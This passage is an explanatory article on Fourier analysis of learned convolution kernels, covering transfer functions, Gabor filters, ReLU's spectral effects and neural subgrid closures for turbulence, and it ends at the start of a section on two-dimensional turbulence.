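# Fourier analysis of learned filters in trained neural networks

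## How a small convolution kernel acts as a filter

Fourier analysis of learned filters is a way of examining a trained convolutional neural network. A neural network is a series of arithmetic steps, called layers, with adjustable numbers called weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. In a convolutional network, most of the weights sit in small arrays called kernels, typically three or five numbers on a side, and each layer slides its kernels over a grid of data such as a photograph or a map of ocean currents. Engineers used kernels for decades before anyone trained them in bulk. They chose the numbers by hand to blur a photograph, sharpen it or pick out its edges, and they could predict the effect of any choice with standard mathematics. Fourier analysis of learned filters applies the same mathematics to kernels whose numbers come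 from training.

The magnitude of a kernel's Fourier transform gives the factor by which the kernel strengthens or weakens structures of each size. It can be plotted as a curve for a one-dimensional kernel or as an image for a two-dimensional one. A low-pass filter preserves large structures and removes small ones. A high-pass filter does the reverse, and a band-pass filter favours structures of intermediate size.

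Fourier analysis of learned filters especially appeals to people who study fluids, since they already describe turbulence by how much of it there is at each scale. In *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models*, Darman, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a network of nine convolution layers to estimate how eddies too small for a coarse ocean model affect the flow that the model does resolve. They then sorted the network's 5×5 kernels into filter classes. Each of these kernels has only twenty-five numbers, so it can change a field only in limited ways, and this limits what anyone can learn by examining it.

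### Sliding a kernel along a grid

Take a row of measurements at equally spaced points and the kernel [1, 2, 1]/4. At each point the kernel adds up a quarter of the left neighbour, half of the point itself and a quarter of the right neighbour, and writes the total into a new row. A lone spike 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 turns into 0, 1, 2, 1, 0. The weights stay the same as the kernel moves along. This operation is convolution, and in symbols it reads

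y[n] = Σ w[k] · x[n − k],

where x is the input row, y the output row, n the position, and k runs over the few positions that the kernel covers (−1, 0 and 1 for a three-point kernel). On a two-dimensional grid the kernel is a small square, and each output value is a weighted sum of a small square of inputs.

A layer usually handles several fields in parallel, each called a channel. The network of Darman and colleagues takes in four channels: two components of velocity at each of two depths. Its hidden layers have 64 channels each. Between two such layers, there is one 5×5 kernel for every pairing of an input channel with an output channel, which makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 kernels in a single layer. Nobody can tell what that many kernels do by looking at them, so a description shorter than the list of weights would be useful.

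This description is possible because convolution is linear and shift-invariant. The lecture handout *Review of Linear Shift-invariant Systems Theory* defines an operation as linear if its response to a weighted sum of two inputs is the same weighted sum of the two separate responses. Shift-invariant means that moving the input three points to the right moves the output three points to the right and changes nothing else. An operation with both properties can change the amplitude and phase of a sine wave but not its frequency.

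### What a kernel does to a wave

A wave on the grid can be written as cos(θn), where n is the index of the grid point and θ is the grid frequency in radians per grid point. At θ = 0 the wave is constant. At θ = π/2 it completes one oscillation every four grid points, and at θ = π one every two, so its values alternate between 1 and −1. The highest grid frequency is π, the Nyquist limit, because any faster oscillation has the same values at the grid points as some slower one. On a grid of N points, a wave that fits exactly completes a whole number of oscillations across the domain. This number is its wavenumber k, and θ = 2πk/N. On a 128-point grid, θ = π/2 corresponds to wavenumber 32, and the finest wave has wavenumber 64.

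Now slide [1, 2, 1]/4 over cos(θn). The output at point n is

[cos(θn − θ) + 2 cos(θn) + cos(θn + θ)] / 4.

The school identity cos(A − B) + cos(A + B) = 2 cos A cos B turns the two outer terms into 2 cos(θn) cos θ, and the whole expression becomes

cos(θn) · (1 + cos θ)/2.

The output is the same wave, at the same frequency, multiplied by a number that depends on θ and the weights but not on the position n.

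A lopsided kernel needs one more idea. Put [−1, 0, 1]/2 over the same wave, so that each output is half the right neighbour minus half the left one, and the result is −sin θ · sin(θn). The frequency has survived again, but the cosine has turned into a sine, which is a cosine moved along by a quarter of an oscillation. So a kernel can do two things to a wave: change its height and shift it sideways. Complex numbers keep track of both in one symbol. Replace cos(θn) by e^{iθn} = cos(θn) + i sin(θn), and the convolution gives

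y[n] = Σ w[k] e^{iθ(n − k)} = e^{iθn} · Σ w[k] e^{−iθk}.

Spetsakis, in *Computer Vision*, goes through the same steps and points out that the exponentials are the only functions that pass through every convolution with nothing but a rescaling. The factor on the right,

W(θ) = Σ w[k] e^{−iθk},

is the kernel's transfer function. It is a complex number for each θ. Its magnitude is the factor by which the kernel multiplies the height of the wave, and its angle, or phase, is the sideways shift.

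The transfer function W(θ) is the Fourier transform of the kernel. The Fourier transform describes a row of numbers as a sum of waves, listing how much of each wave the row contains and with what phase. Its entry for wavenumber θ is the sum of the row's numbers, each multiplied by e^{−iθn}, where n is the number's position in the row. When the row is the kernel's weights, this sum is exactly W(θ).

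Any row of N numbers is a sum of N waves. Convolution is linear, so it acts on each wave separately, and it multiplies the wave with wavenumber k by W(2πk/N). The transform of the output at each wavenumber is therefore the transform of the input times the transform of the kernel, which is the convolution theorem.

The argument assumes that the grid wraps around, so that the last point is a neighbour of the first. Otherwise the wave breaks off at the edge. The domain in the ocean model of Darman and colleagues is periodic in both directions, so the assumption fits the physics there. For a photograph it is an approximation near the border. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, a mathematical study of how image-generating networks train, use matrices to describe the wrap-around case. Sliding a kernel around a ring of N points is multiplication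 by an N×N matrix in which each row is the row above shifted one place along. The Fourier waves diagonalise every matrix of this form, so these matrices differ only in the factors by which they multiply the waves.

What machine-learning libraries call convolution is actually cross-correlation. They compute Σ w[k] · x[n + k], without reversing the kernel as textbook convolution does. For real weights, this replaces W(θ) with its complex conjugate, a result the *Field Guide to Image Processing* gives for correlation in general. The phase changes sign, but the magnitude stays the same. A symmetric kernel gives the same output under both conventions, while the output of [−1, 0, 1]/2 changes sign. The labels low-pass, band-pass and high-pass apply under both conventions because they depend only on magnitude.

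### Three-point kernels in full

With the formula in hand, the standard small kernels take a line each.

The kernel [1, 2, 1]/4 is a low-pass filter with transfer function (1 + cos θ)/2. This function falls steadily from 1 for a constant field to 1/2 at four points per oscillation and 0 at the Nyquist limit. The textbook chapter *Blur Filters* recommends the kernel because its transfer function has no ripples and is exactly zero at the finest oscillation.

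Subtracting the blurred field from the original leaves the fine detail. The kernel [0, 1, 0] returns the original field, so the high-pass kernel is [0, 1, 0] − [1, 2, 1]/4 = [−1, 2, −1]/4. The transfer functions subtract in the same way, 1 − (1 + cos θ)/2 = (1 − cos θ)/2, which gives 0, 1/2 and 1 at the three test frequencies.

For the kernel [−1, 0, 1]/2, the two exponentials combine into i sin θ (with the software's sign convention), which has magnitude |sin θ|. The magnitude is 0 for a constant input, 1 at θ = π/2 and 0 again at the Nyquist limit, θ = π, so the kernel is a band-pass filter.

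The kernel [1, 0, −1] also approximates a derivative, since half the difference between the right and left neighbours is the usual estimate of a slope. In Fourier terms, the exact derivative multiplies a wave by iθ, while this estimate multiplies it by i sin θ, which is close to iθ when θ is small. With sixteen points per oscillation, the estimate is less than 3 per cent too low. With four points, the factor's magnitude is 1 instead of 1.57, and for the finest wave it is zero. The chapter *Image Derivatives*, from the same textbook, explains these errors by factoring the kernel into the two-point difference [1, −1] followed by the two-point sum [1, 1], which means that it blurs as well as differentiates.

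That factoring shows that two kernels can approximate the same derivative but belong to different filter classes. The bare difference [1, −1] also estimates the slope, and it is closer to the ideal factor than the earlier kernel, though it shifts the output by half a grid point. Its magnitude, 2 sin(θ/2), rises all the way to the Nyquist limit, so it is high-pass, while the earlier kernel is band-pass. The high-pass kernel [−1, 2, −1]/4 is likewise a second derivative, up to sign and scale. A kernel can therefore have two labels, one for the quantity it approximates on smooth fields and one for the scales it passes.

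| Kernel | Size of the transfer function | θ = 0 | θ = π/2 | θ = π | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 1]/4 | (1 + cos θ)/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | low-pass |
| [−1, 2, −1]/4 | (1 − cos θ)/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | high-pass |
| [−1, 0, 1]/2 | sin θ | 0 | 1 | 0 | band-pass |

A small example confirms the table. The repeating row 8, 4, 4, 4 is the sum of a constant 5, a wave of height 2 at θ = π/2, and an alternation 1, −1 of height 1. The low-pass kernel turns the row into 6, 5, 4, 5, which keeps the mean of 5, halves the wave's height to 1, and removes the alternation. The high-pass kernel gives 2, −1, 0, −1, which is the other half of the wave plus the whole alternation. The kernel [−1, 0, 1]/2 gives 0, −2, 0, 2. The wave keeps its full height but shifts by a quarter of an oscillation, and the constant and the alternation vanish.

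The transfer function's value at θ = 0 is always the sum of the weights, because every exponential equals 1 there. Hand-made blurs have weights that add to 1 so that a picture keeps its brightness, but a trained kernel's weights can have a different sum, so its whole curve may sit higher or lower. The label therefore usually depends on the curve's shape. Most kernels are also less tidy than these examples. Even the plain three-point average [1, 1, 1]/3 has the transfer function (1 + 2 cos θ)/3, which reaches zero for oscillations three samples long and is negative for shorter ones, so the finest alternation comes through inverted at a third of its amplitude. *Blur Filters* treats this as a defect in a blurring filter, but the kernel is still low-pass by any ordinary use of the word.

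### From rows to squares

In two dimensions, a wave has a horizontal frequency θx and a vertical frequency θy, and the transfer function depends on both. Plots of it normally put zero frequency in the centre, so the plot of a low-pass kernel is bright there. The corners, where both frequencies equal π, correspond to the chequerboard, the finest pattern a square grid can hold.

When a square kernel is the product of a row and a column, its transfer function is the product of the two one-dimensional ones. Blurring with [1, 2, 1]/4 in both directions gives (1 + cos θx)/2 · (1 + cos θy)/2, which removes a chequerboard completely; the plain 3×3 average lets a ninth of it through. A mixed product is more interesting. Take [−1, 0, 1]/2 across and [1, 2, 1]/4 down, and the result is a classic edge detector, the Sobel operator (up to scale):

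[−1, 0, 1; −2, 0, 2; −1, 0, 1]/8.

The 3×3 Sobel kernel for horizontal gradients, scaled by 1/8, has a transfer function of magnitude |sin θx| · (1 + cos θy)/2, where θx and θy are the horizontal and vertical frequencies in radians per pixel. The kernel is band-pass horizontally and low-pass vertically, and it responds most strongly to vertical stripes with a period of four pixels. A kernel of nine numbers can therefore be selective for both orientation and scale.

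Not every square kernel factors like this. The five-point Laplacian, which has −4 in the middle and 1 on each of the four sides, measures discrete curvature as a sum of two second derivatives. It multiplies each wave by 2 cos θx + 2 cos θy − 4, which runs from 0 at the centre of the plot to −8 in the corners. The filter is therefore high-pass, and its response to long waves is nearly the same in all directions.

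Darman and colleagues give each kernel a label of this sort by locating the pair of wavenumbers at which the magnitude of its transform is largest. The rule always gives a label, even for a kernel filled with random numbers. They note that some of their kernels have several large peaks. The rule fails, for example, on [1, 0, 2, 0, 1]/4, which is made by spreading out the low-pass kernel. Its transfer function is (1 + cos 2θ)/2, so it passes both the largest structures and the finest alternation in full and blocks the waves halfway between. The labels "low-pass" and "high-pass" each describe only part of this behavior.

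### How coarse a small kernel is

The curves so far are all broad. For example, the band-pass kernel [−1, 0, 1]/2 has a magnitude of at least one half for every θ from π/6 to 5π/6, which is two-thirds of the range. On a 128-point grid, this band covers wavenumbers 11 to 53.

Going from three points to five helps less than one might hope. The average of five neighbouring points has the transfer function

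(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5.

On the 128-point grid, the five-point average multiplies wavenumber 1 by 0.998 and wavenumber 5 by 0.941, so it preserves a structure that spans the domain and one a fifth as long almost equally well. The factor falls to about 0.775 at wavenumber 10 and about 0.27 at wavenumber 20, and crosses zero near 25.6, where five grid points hold exactly one oscillation. It then turns negative, reaching −0.25 at wavenumber 37, before rising to 0.2 for the finest wave. This average cannot keep wavenumbers up to 10 and remove everything from 15 up.

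A five-point kernel allows only limited control over the frequency response, whatever its weights. If the kernel is symmetric, its transfer function is a constant plus multiples of cos θ and cos 2θ. Since cos 2θ = 2 cos²θ − 1, this is a quadratic in cos θ, so it has at most one hump or dip between the largest scale and the finest, and its values at any three frequencies in that range determine all the others. An asymmetric kernel has five free weights, which is still very few for controlling the response at 64 wavenumbers.

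The more concentrated a function is in space, the more widely its Fourier transform spreads over frequency. For example, the transform of a Gaussian (a bell curve) of width σ grid points is another Gaussian, of width 1/σ radians per point. A kernel therefore has to be wide to be selective about scale, which limits how selective a 5×5 kernel can be.

Published plots of kernel transforms look much more detailed than the kernels themselves. A kernel's transform must be on the same grid as the transform of a whole field before the two can be multiplied, so analysts place the 5×5 kernel in a large array of zeros and transform that array. The kernel's position in the array affects only the phase. Darman and colleagues pad to 64×64. Padding to 128×128 produces a smooth surface of 16,384 values, with ridges and peaks that appear well resolved.

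Every value in the padded transform comes from the same 25 weights. The added zeros contribute nothing to the sum that defines W, so a larger grid evaluates the same function at more closely spaced frequencies, and neighbouring pixels in the padded plot are not separate observations. The 25 entries of the unpadded 5×5 transform already determine the weights exactly, and therefore the entire smooth surface. Those entries lie 2π/5 apart in θ, or 25.6 wavenumbers on a 128-point grid. The padded plot lets one read the position of a peak to the nearest whole wavenumber, but the peak is about twenty wavenumbers wide, and a slight change in the weights can move its highest point a long way.

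Wang and Pehlevan find the same constraint when they analyze how a kernel changes during training. If the kernel is as wide as the signal, each wavenumber has its own factor, which training can adjust without changing the others. The Fourier factors of a narrower kernel are so strongly coupled that Wang and Pehlevan stop describing the weights in Fourier terms and work with small patches of the input instead.

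### Gabor filters, and what five points leave of them

One more class of filter comes up constantly in writing about trained networks. A Gabor filter is a sinusoid multiplied by a Gaussian. In one dimension,

g[n] = e^{−n²/(2σ²)} · cos(θ₀n + φ),

where σ is the width of the Gaussian, θ₀ the frequency of the wave and φ its phase: φ = 0 gives the cosine version, and φ = −π/2 gives the sine version. In two dimensions the Gaussian becomes a round bump and the wave runs in some chosen direction across it. The Gaussian restricts the filter to one neighbourhood, and the wave picks out a scale and an orientation, so the filter is selective for position, scale and orientation at once. In Fourier terms its transfer function is a pair of Gaussian bumps of width 1/σ, one at θ₀ and its mirror image at −θ₀.

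Gabor filters model certain cells in the mammalian visual cortex well, and they have long been used to analyse texture. Some engineers have also built them directly into networks. Sarwar, Panda and Roy (2017), in *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the six trainable 5×5 kernels in the first layer of a small digit-reading network with six fixed Gabor kernels at 30-degree steps. The network lost 0.62 per cent in accuracy against a baseline of 99.09 per cent. This shows that a 5×5 Gabor kernel is a workable component, but not whether it still behaves like a Gabor filter. Five points on a line are enough to test that.

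Let σ = 1 and θ₀ = π/2, the middle of the frequency range. At n = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 the Gaussian has the values 0.135, 0.607, 1, 0.607, 0.135. The sine wave has the values 0, −1, 0, 1, 0. Their product is

0.607 × [0, −1, 0, 1, 0].

This is the derivative kernel from the table times a constant, so at this size the sine Gabor filter and the central difference are the same filter up to scale. Inspecting the weights therefore can't show which of the two a network has learned. *Image Derivatives* notes a weaker resemblance between full-size filters, where repeated derivatives of a Gaussian look much like waves under a Gaussian window, although their Fourier transforms differ.

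The cosine version does worse. The cosine has the values −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, and the product is [−0.135, 0, 1, 0, −0.135], with the transfer function 1 − 0.27 cos 2θ. The factor is 1.27 at the peak frequency, π/2, and 0.73 for both a constant field and the finest alternation. The rule of the largest peak classifies this as a band-pass filter, but it passes every frequency, and the peak frequency comes through only 1.74 times as strongly as the ones the filter is supposed to reject. For most purposes, the output is a copy of the input with the frequencies near π/2 slightly emphasised.

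The main problem is that the bump in the transfer function is too wide. With σ = 1, its width is one radian per point, or about 20 wavenumbers on a 128-point grid, and its tails reach zero frequency on one side and the Nyquist limit on the other. Cutting the Gaussian off after two points matters less, since a longer array with the same σ would give nearly the same figures. Widening the Gaussian to σ = 3 would narrow the bump and fix the problem almost completely, but *Blur Filters* recommends sampling a Gaussian out to three standard deviations on each side, which for σ = 3 requires a 19-point kernel.

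The term "Gabor" therefore describes a 5×5 kernel only loosely. It can reasonably mean that the kernel's Fourier transform peaks away from both zero frequency and the corners of the frequency plane, perhaps with a preferred direction. But a 5×5 kernel is too small to have the sharp selectivity of the Gabor filters used in vision science, which are many pixels wide.

### Four things that go by the name "spectral"

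The Fourier transform of a kernel depends only on the kernel's weights, so it can be computed without any input and stays fixed once training ends. Papers on neural networks also use "spectrum" and "spectral" for three other things, sometimes in the same paper.

A closely related quantity is the activation spectrum, the Fourier transform of the values that a layer outputs for a given input. It depends on the input as well as the weights, so a low-pass kernel applied to a field with no large structures will produce an output with no large structures. A conclusion about the spectrum of the weights therefore needs further argument before it can be applied to the spectrum of the activations, and vice versa. Darman and colleagues use separate symbols for the two, and use the weight spectra to describe the filters and the activation spectra to trace where a network goes wrong on an unfamiliar flow.

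Frequency can also describe the function that the whole network computes, where it measures how rapidly the output oscillates as the input changes, not as position on a grid changes. For example, a network that takes a single number x and approximates sin(50x) has learned a high-frequency function, even if it contains no convolutions. "Spectral bias", the tendency of gradient-trained networks to fit the low-frequency parts of a function first, originally referred to this kind of frequency. Wang and Pehlevan have since applied the term to the order in which a network learns patterns in its training data, starting with those of largest variance. In natural images these are mostly the coarse patterns, so the two usages often agree in practice, although variance and frequency are different quantities.

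The remaining sense of "spectrum" comes from linear algebra, where it means the set of a matrix's eigenvalues or, more loosely, its singular values. These are the factors by which the matrix stretches certain special directions, and researchers compute them for the weight matrices of all kinds of networks. This sense matches the Fourier one in one case, when a single kernel slides around a ring. The special directions are then the Fourier waves, and the eigenvalues are the values of the transfer function. The special directions of a general weight matrix depend on its weights and have no associated wavelength or scale, so computing its singular values is not Fourier analysis, and we can't infer low-pass or high-pass behaviour from them.

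## What channels, layers and nonlinearity do to a filter's effect

A transfer function fully describes what one kernel does to one field, but a network's output depends on how the results of thousands of kernels combine. The network adds up the results from different channels and feeds the totals into further layers. Between layers it also sets every negative value to zero, after which a wave no longer stays at a single frequency.

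Subel, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the physics of transfer learning in data-driven turbulence modeling*, used networks that make a convenient example, because they consist of eleven convolution layers on a 128×128 grid and nothing else. Two channels go in: the vorticity ω, which measures how fast the fluid rotates at each point, and the stream function ψ, whose contours the flow follows. One channel comes out, an estimate of how unresolved eddies affect the resolved flow. Every layer in between has 64 channels. A layer computes

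h_j = Σ_i w_ji ∗ x_i + b_j,  y_j = max(0, h_j).

Here x_i is input channel i, w_ji is the 5×5 kernel that connects it to output channel j, and ∗ is convolution. The bias b_j is a constant that the layer adds at every grid point. The sum h_j is the linear activation, and max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit (ReLU). The last layer has no ReLU.

### Adding the channels

Apart from the bias, which affects only wavenumber zero, the Fourier transform of the first equation is

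ĥ_j(k) = Σ_i W_ji(k) x̂_i(k),

where a hat marks the transform of a field and k stands for the pair of wavenumbers in two dimensions. The 64 terms are complex numbers, so they can reinforce each other or cancel. The usual plot of a kernel shows only the magnitude of W_ji and discards the phase, which determines whether they cancel.

Two channels are enough to see the effect. Let both hold the same one-dimensional field, and give them the kernels [1, 6, 1]/8 and −[1, 2, 1]/4. The magnitudes of the transfer functions are (3 + cos θ)/4 and (1 + cos θ)/2. Both fall steadily from 1 at the largest scale, so both kernels are low-pass. Their sum is

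(3 + cos θ)/4 − (1 + cos θ)/2 = (1 − cos θ)/4,

which is half the transfer function of the high-pass kernel [−1, 2, −1]/4. The two low-pass kernels together make a high-pass filter. On the repeating row 8, 4, 4, 4, the first kernel gives 7, 4.5, 4, 4.5 and the second gives −6, −5, −4, −5. The total is 1, −0.5, 0, −0.5, from which the mean has vanished.

The cancellation depends on how the two channels are related. If the second channel holds the negative of the first field, the same two kernels give (5 + 3 cos θ)/4, which is low-pass. If the two fields are unrelated, there is no fixed cancellation. In a hidden layer, the relation between channels changes with the input, so the weights alone do not determine the combined filter.

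The input channels of the turbulence networks do have a fixed relation, because the vorticity ω is minus the Laplacian of the stream function ψ. In Fourier space, this means ω̂ = κ²ψ̂, where κ is the length of the wavenumber pair. Ignoring any rescaling of the inputs, each first-layer channel is therefore a filter on ψ alone, with transfer function W_ψ + κ²W_ω. A kernel that copies the vorticity unchanged has a flat transfer function relative to the vorticity, but relative to the stream function it is a high-pass filter that amplifies wavenumber 10 a hundred times more than wavenumber 1.

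### Stacking layers without the nonlinearity

Suppose for a moment that the layers have no ReLU and no biases. The values of the 64 channels at one wavenumber form a column of 64 complex numbers, and a layer multiplies this column by a 64×64 matrix W(k) whose entries are the transfer functions W_ji(k). The next layer multiplies the result by its own matrix, so layers 2 and 3 together give

ŷ(k) = W₃(k) W₂(k) x̂(k).

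Each wavenumber has its own matrices and does not mix with the others. In the product of these matrices, the entry linking input i to output j is a sum over the 64 intermediate channels. If the network had only one channel throughout, the matrices would be single numbers and the transfer functions would simply multiply.

The product over all eleven layers is a matrix with one row and two columns, because the network has one output and two inputs. The linear network would therefore amount to two transfer functions, one for ω and one for ψ. Each is a sum over 64¹⁰ (about 10¹⁸) routes through the channels, and a single kernel lies on only a small fraction of these routes.

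Stacking layers also partly overcomes the coarse frequency response of small kernels. Eleven five-point kernels in a row span 45 grid points, which allows a much sharper response than five points do. Even the three-point blur [1, 2, 1]/4 becomes more selective when repeated. On a 128-point grid, one pass multiplies the amplitudes at wavenumbers 10 and 20 by 0.94 and 0.78, while eleven passes multiply them by 0.51 and 0.06.

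Different sets of kernels can also give a linear network the same output. For example, one can replace two hidden channels a and b with a + b and a − b and adjust the next layer to undo the change. The kernels that produce these channels are then sums and differences of the old ones, and the difference of two low-pass kernels may well be high-pass. ReLU rules out this exchange because it acts on each channel separately, but it still allows rescaling. Multiplying the kernels and bias that produce a channel by ten and dividing the next layer's kernels for that channel by ten leaves the output unchanged. The height of one kernel's transfer function therefore means little without the kernels that come after it.

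### What ReLU does to a spectrum

ReLU multiplies the linear activation h by a mask m, which is 1 where h is positive and 0 elsewhere. By the convolution theorem, multiplying two fields on the grid means convolving their transforms. On an N×N grid this gives

ŷ(k) = (1/N²) Σ_k′ m̂(k − k′) ĥ(k′),

m̂(k) = Σ_α exp(−i k·x_α),

where the second sum runs over the grid points x_α at which h is positive. Substituting the channel sum and the bias for ĥ gives the activation spectrum of a complete layer. Subel and colleagues derive this expression, and Darman and colleagues use it for their ocean network. Both leave out the constant 1/N², which affects only the overall height.

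m̂(0) is the number of grid points where h is positive, so m̂(0)/N² is the fraction of each wave that stays at its original wavenumber. The other values of m̂ move part of a wave from k′ to k whenever the pattern of positive and negative regions contains the wavenumber k − k′. If h is positive everywhere, the mask is constant, so every wave keeps its wavenumber and the layer is linear. If h is negative everywhere, the channel's output is zero and the kernels that feed it have no effect for that input.

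The bias matters more here than in the linear sum. It still adds only a constant to h, but it moves the boundary between positive and negative regions, which changes the output at every wavenumber. Batch normalisation, which subtracts a channel's mean and rescales it, has a similar effect. *Image classification in frequency domain with 2SReLU* (2020) notes that ReLU does not change non-negative signals, so it has more effect if they are centred first.

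The expression is exact, but it does not give the layer a transfer function, because the mask depends on h. Computing the mask requires the values of h on the grid, which depend on the phases of all its waves. The kernels and the input's power spectrum are therefore not enough to compute the activation spectrum.

A single cosine shows the mechanism. The mask of cos x is a square wave,

1/2 + (2/π) cos x − (2/3π) cos 3x + (2/5π) cos 5x − …

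Multiplying by cos x splits each term into a sum and a difference of wavenumbers. The cos 2x term, for example, receives 1/π from the second term of the mask and −1/(3π) from the third. The result is

ReLU(cos x) = 1/π + ½ cos x + (2/3π) cos 2x − (2/15π) cos 4x + …

Applying ReLU to a sine wave adds a constant, called the DC component, and waves at even multiples of the original wavenumber. Half of the output's power remains at the original wavenumber, about 40 per cent is in the constant, and 9 per cent is at twice the original wavenumber. Kechris, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *DC is all you need*, reach the same general result from a Taylor expansion of ReLU. Their experiments suggest that the DC component helps a network extract features related to the frequency content of its input.

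When the input contains two waves, ReLU can also create structure at a larger scale than either. For example, the two waves in cos 20x + cos 21x drift in and out of step once across the domain, so the fine oscillation is strong in one part and weak in another. Their sum contains no large-scale wave because positive and negative values balance everywhere. ReLU removes the negative values, which produces a wave of amplitude 0.27 at wavenumber 1. A low-pass kernel in the next layer can then isolate this wave.

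A high-pass kernel in an early layer can therefore contribute to the large scales of the output, through a map of where the small scales are strong. How much this happens in a trained network has to be measured. Subel and colleagues found that ReLU contributed significantly to the spectral changes from re-training in only one of their three cases.

### Aliasing, stride and pooling

On a grid, some of the new waves are too fine to represent. Doubling wavenumber 40 on a 128-point grid gives 80, which has the same values at the grid points as wavenumber 48. This effect, called aliasing, makes the result of ReLU depend on where a wave falls relative to the grid points. ReLU turns the row 1, 0, −1, 0 into 1, 0, 0, 0, which has a mean of 0.25 and a component that alternates between 0.25 and −0.25. Shifted by half a grid spacing, the same wave gives the row 0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71. ReLU turns this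 into 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0, which has a mean of 0.35 and no alternating component.

Many image networks also shrink the grid between layers. A layer with a stride of two computes its output only at every second point, so frequencies θ and θ + π become indistinguishable, and the fastest alternating pattern, 1, −1, 1, −1, becomes a constant. Unless a low-pass filter comes first, high frequencies stay in the data as false large-scale structure. *Image classification in frequency domain with 2SReLU* treats lowering the resolution as removing high frequencies, which is true only with such a filter.

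Average pooling replaces each small block with its mean, which is a blur followed by a stride. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each block. This coarsens the grid and is nonlinear, so max pooling has no transfer function. The turbulence networks keep the full grid throughout, so the problem does not arise there, but Subel and colleagues caution that networks with pooling layers might need a modified analysis.

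In principle, the whole network can be described spectrally from end to end. For a fixed input, all the masks are fixed, and the network reduces to a product of matrices plus a constant. But the masks mix wavenumbers, so a hidden layer needs one matrix that acts on all 16,384 wavenumbers and all 64 channels together, rather than a separate 64×64 matrix for each wavenumber. This matrix has more than a million rows and changes with the input. Subel and colleagues suggest that theoretical work on spectral bias could help here, though the term originally referred to a different kind of frequency.

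The practical alternative is to measure the activation spectrum after each layer. Darman and colleagues did this to trace a correction from the second layer, where it could be slight, through the later layers to the output. They concede that sorting kernels into filter classes does not fully explain how the kernels process different scales.

### The product inside a subgrid closure

In turbulence modeling, the quantity the network has to estimate is nonlinear in the velocities. A coarse model holds the smoothed velocities ū and v̄, where the bar means smoothing over a width Δ. Its equations also need the smoothed product of the two velocities, which differs from the product ū v̄. This difference is the subgrid stress, and a subgrid closure is a formula or network that estimates such terms from the resolved flow.

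A short expansion gives the leading term. A Gaussian filter of width Δ multiplies wavenumber k by exp(−k²Δ²/24), so it changes a smooth one-dimensional field a into approximately a + (Δ²/24)a″, where each prime marks a derivative. Apply this to the product ab, and subtract the product of the smoothed a and the smoothed b. What remains is

(Δ²/24)[(ab)″ − a″b − ab″] = (Δ²/12) a′b′.

In two dimensions, the same argument gives the stress component

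τ_xy ≈ (Δ²/12)(∂ū/∂x · ∂v̄/∂x + ∂ū/∂y · ∂v̄/∂y).

Researchers in fluid dynamics call this the nonlinear gradient model, which dates from the 1970s. Subel and colleagues' networks predict a related term for the vorticity equation. The leading part of that term is also a sum of products, here of second derivatives of ω and ψ.

Linear filters can compute the derivatives but not their product. If the velocities double, the stress quadruples, while the output of any linear filter only doubles. Without biases, a ReLU network would fail the same test, since doubling its input also doubles its output. With biases it can approximate a square. Between 0 and 3, the function

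ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2)

matches x² at every whole number and is never more than a quarter away from it. Mirror-image terms cover negative x. A product then follows from two squares, because ab = [(a + b)² − (a − b)²]/4.

If a network used this construction to square a velocity gradient, three of its channels would have the same derivative kernel, and so the same Fourier transform and the same filter label. They would differ only in their biases (0, −1 and −2) and in the weights (1, 2 and 2) with which the next layer adds them. A trained network may well multiply in some other way, but the example shows that kernel spectra can identify the scales and derivatives available to a network without showing how it multiplies them.

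The choice of product has large physical consequences. The Smagorinsky model, a standard closure from 1963, and the nonlinear gradient model both use only first derivatives of the velocity, so a table of derivative kernels would not distinguish them. The Smagorinsky model combines these derivatives into an extra viscosity that removes energy from the resolved flow. Its estimates correlate at less than 0.5 with the true stress, yet simulations with it are stable. The nonlinear gradient model correlates at above 0.9, but simulations with it tend to break down.

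Jakhar, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Closed-form Equations for Subgrid-scale Closures from High-fidelity Data*, searched directly for a formula for the subgrid terms. They ran detailed simulations of two-dimensional turbulence and of convection between a warm and a cool plate, then smoothed the results to obtain the true subgrid terms. A sparse regression method selected terms from a library of velocity derivatives and their products, which contained 546 candidates for the stress. The method discards terms with uncertain coefficients, and the researchers set the cutoff where adding more terms improved the fit little.

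The regression recovered the nonlinear gradient model, with correlations of about 0.99 in two-dimensional turbulence. For a Gaussian filter, the fitted coefficient averaged Δ²/11.72, close to the theoretical Δ²/12. It was the same at Reynolds numbers of 20,000 and 100,000, where a higher number means viscosity is weaker relative to the flow's inertia. Smoothing with a Gaussian and then a box filter gave Δ²/5.73, where the theoretical value is Δ²/6. A filter that cuts off sharply at one wavenumber gave no consistent formula, as expected, because it has no Taylor expansion. The coefficient therefore depends on the smoothing filter rather than the particular flow.

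Simulations that used the recovered formula were nevertheless unstable. In two dimensions, the products in the formula combine so that the stress transfers no kinetic energy between resolved and unresolved scales. This fault was not apparent from the correlation with the true stress, which was high.

In *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure*, Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh (2025) repeated the search with 930 candidate terms and required the formula to reproduce the energy transfer as well as the stress. This time the regression added the next term of the expansion, (Δ⁴/288) times a sum of products of second derivatives. The longer formula reproduces about 62 per cent of the average energy transfer. Simulations with it remain stable if the coarse grid captures more than 80 per cent of the flow's enstrophy (half the squared vorticity).

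Both searches used smoothed flow data and no convolutional network. They found a formula that a network trained on similar data might approximate, but they are not evidence that any network has learned it. Derivative-like kernels would be weak evidence, because they cannot distinguish the gradient model from Smagorinsky's. A stronger test would vary the strengths of two velocity gradients independently and check whether the network's output follows their product.

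## Filters in networks trained on two-dimensional turbulence

Subel and colleagues published their study of these eleven-layer networks in *PNAS Nexus* in January 2023. A network trained on one flow tends to fail on another, but re-training part of it on a little data from the new flow often fixes the problem. The researchers wanted to know which part to re-train. They tried the possible choices, then used Fourier transforms of the kernels to explain why some worked better than others.

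### The subgrid closure problem

Two-dimensional turbulence is a common test bed for models of the atmosphere and ocean. Its vorticity ω changes according to

∂ω/∂t + N(ω, ψ) = (1/Re) ∇²ω − f − rω.

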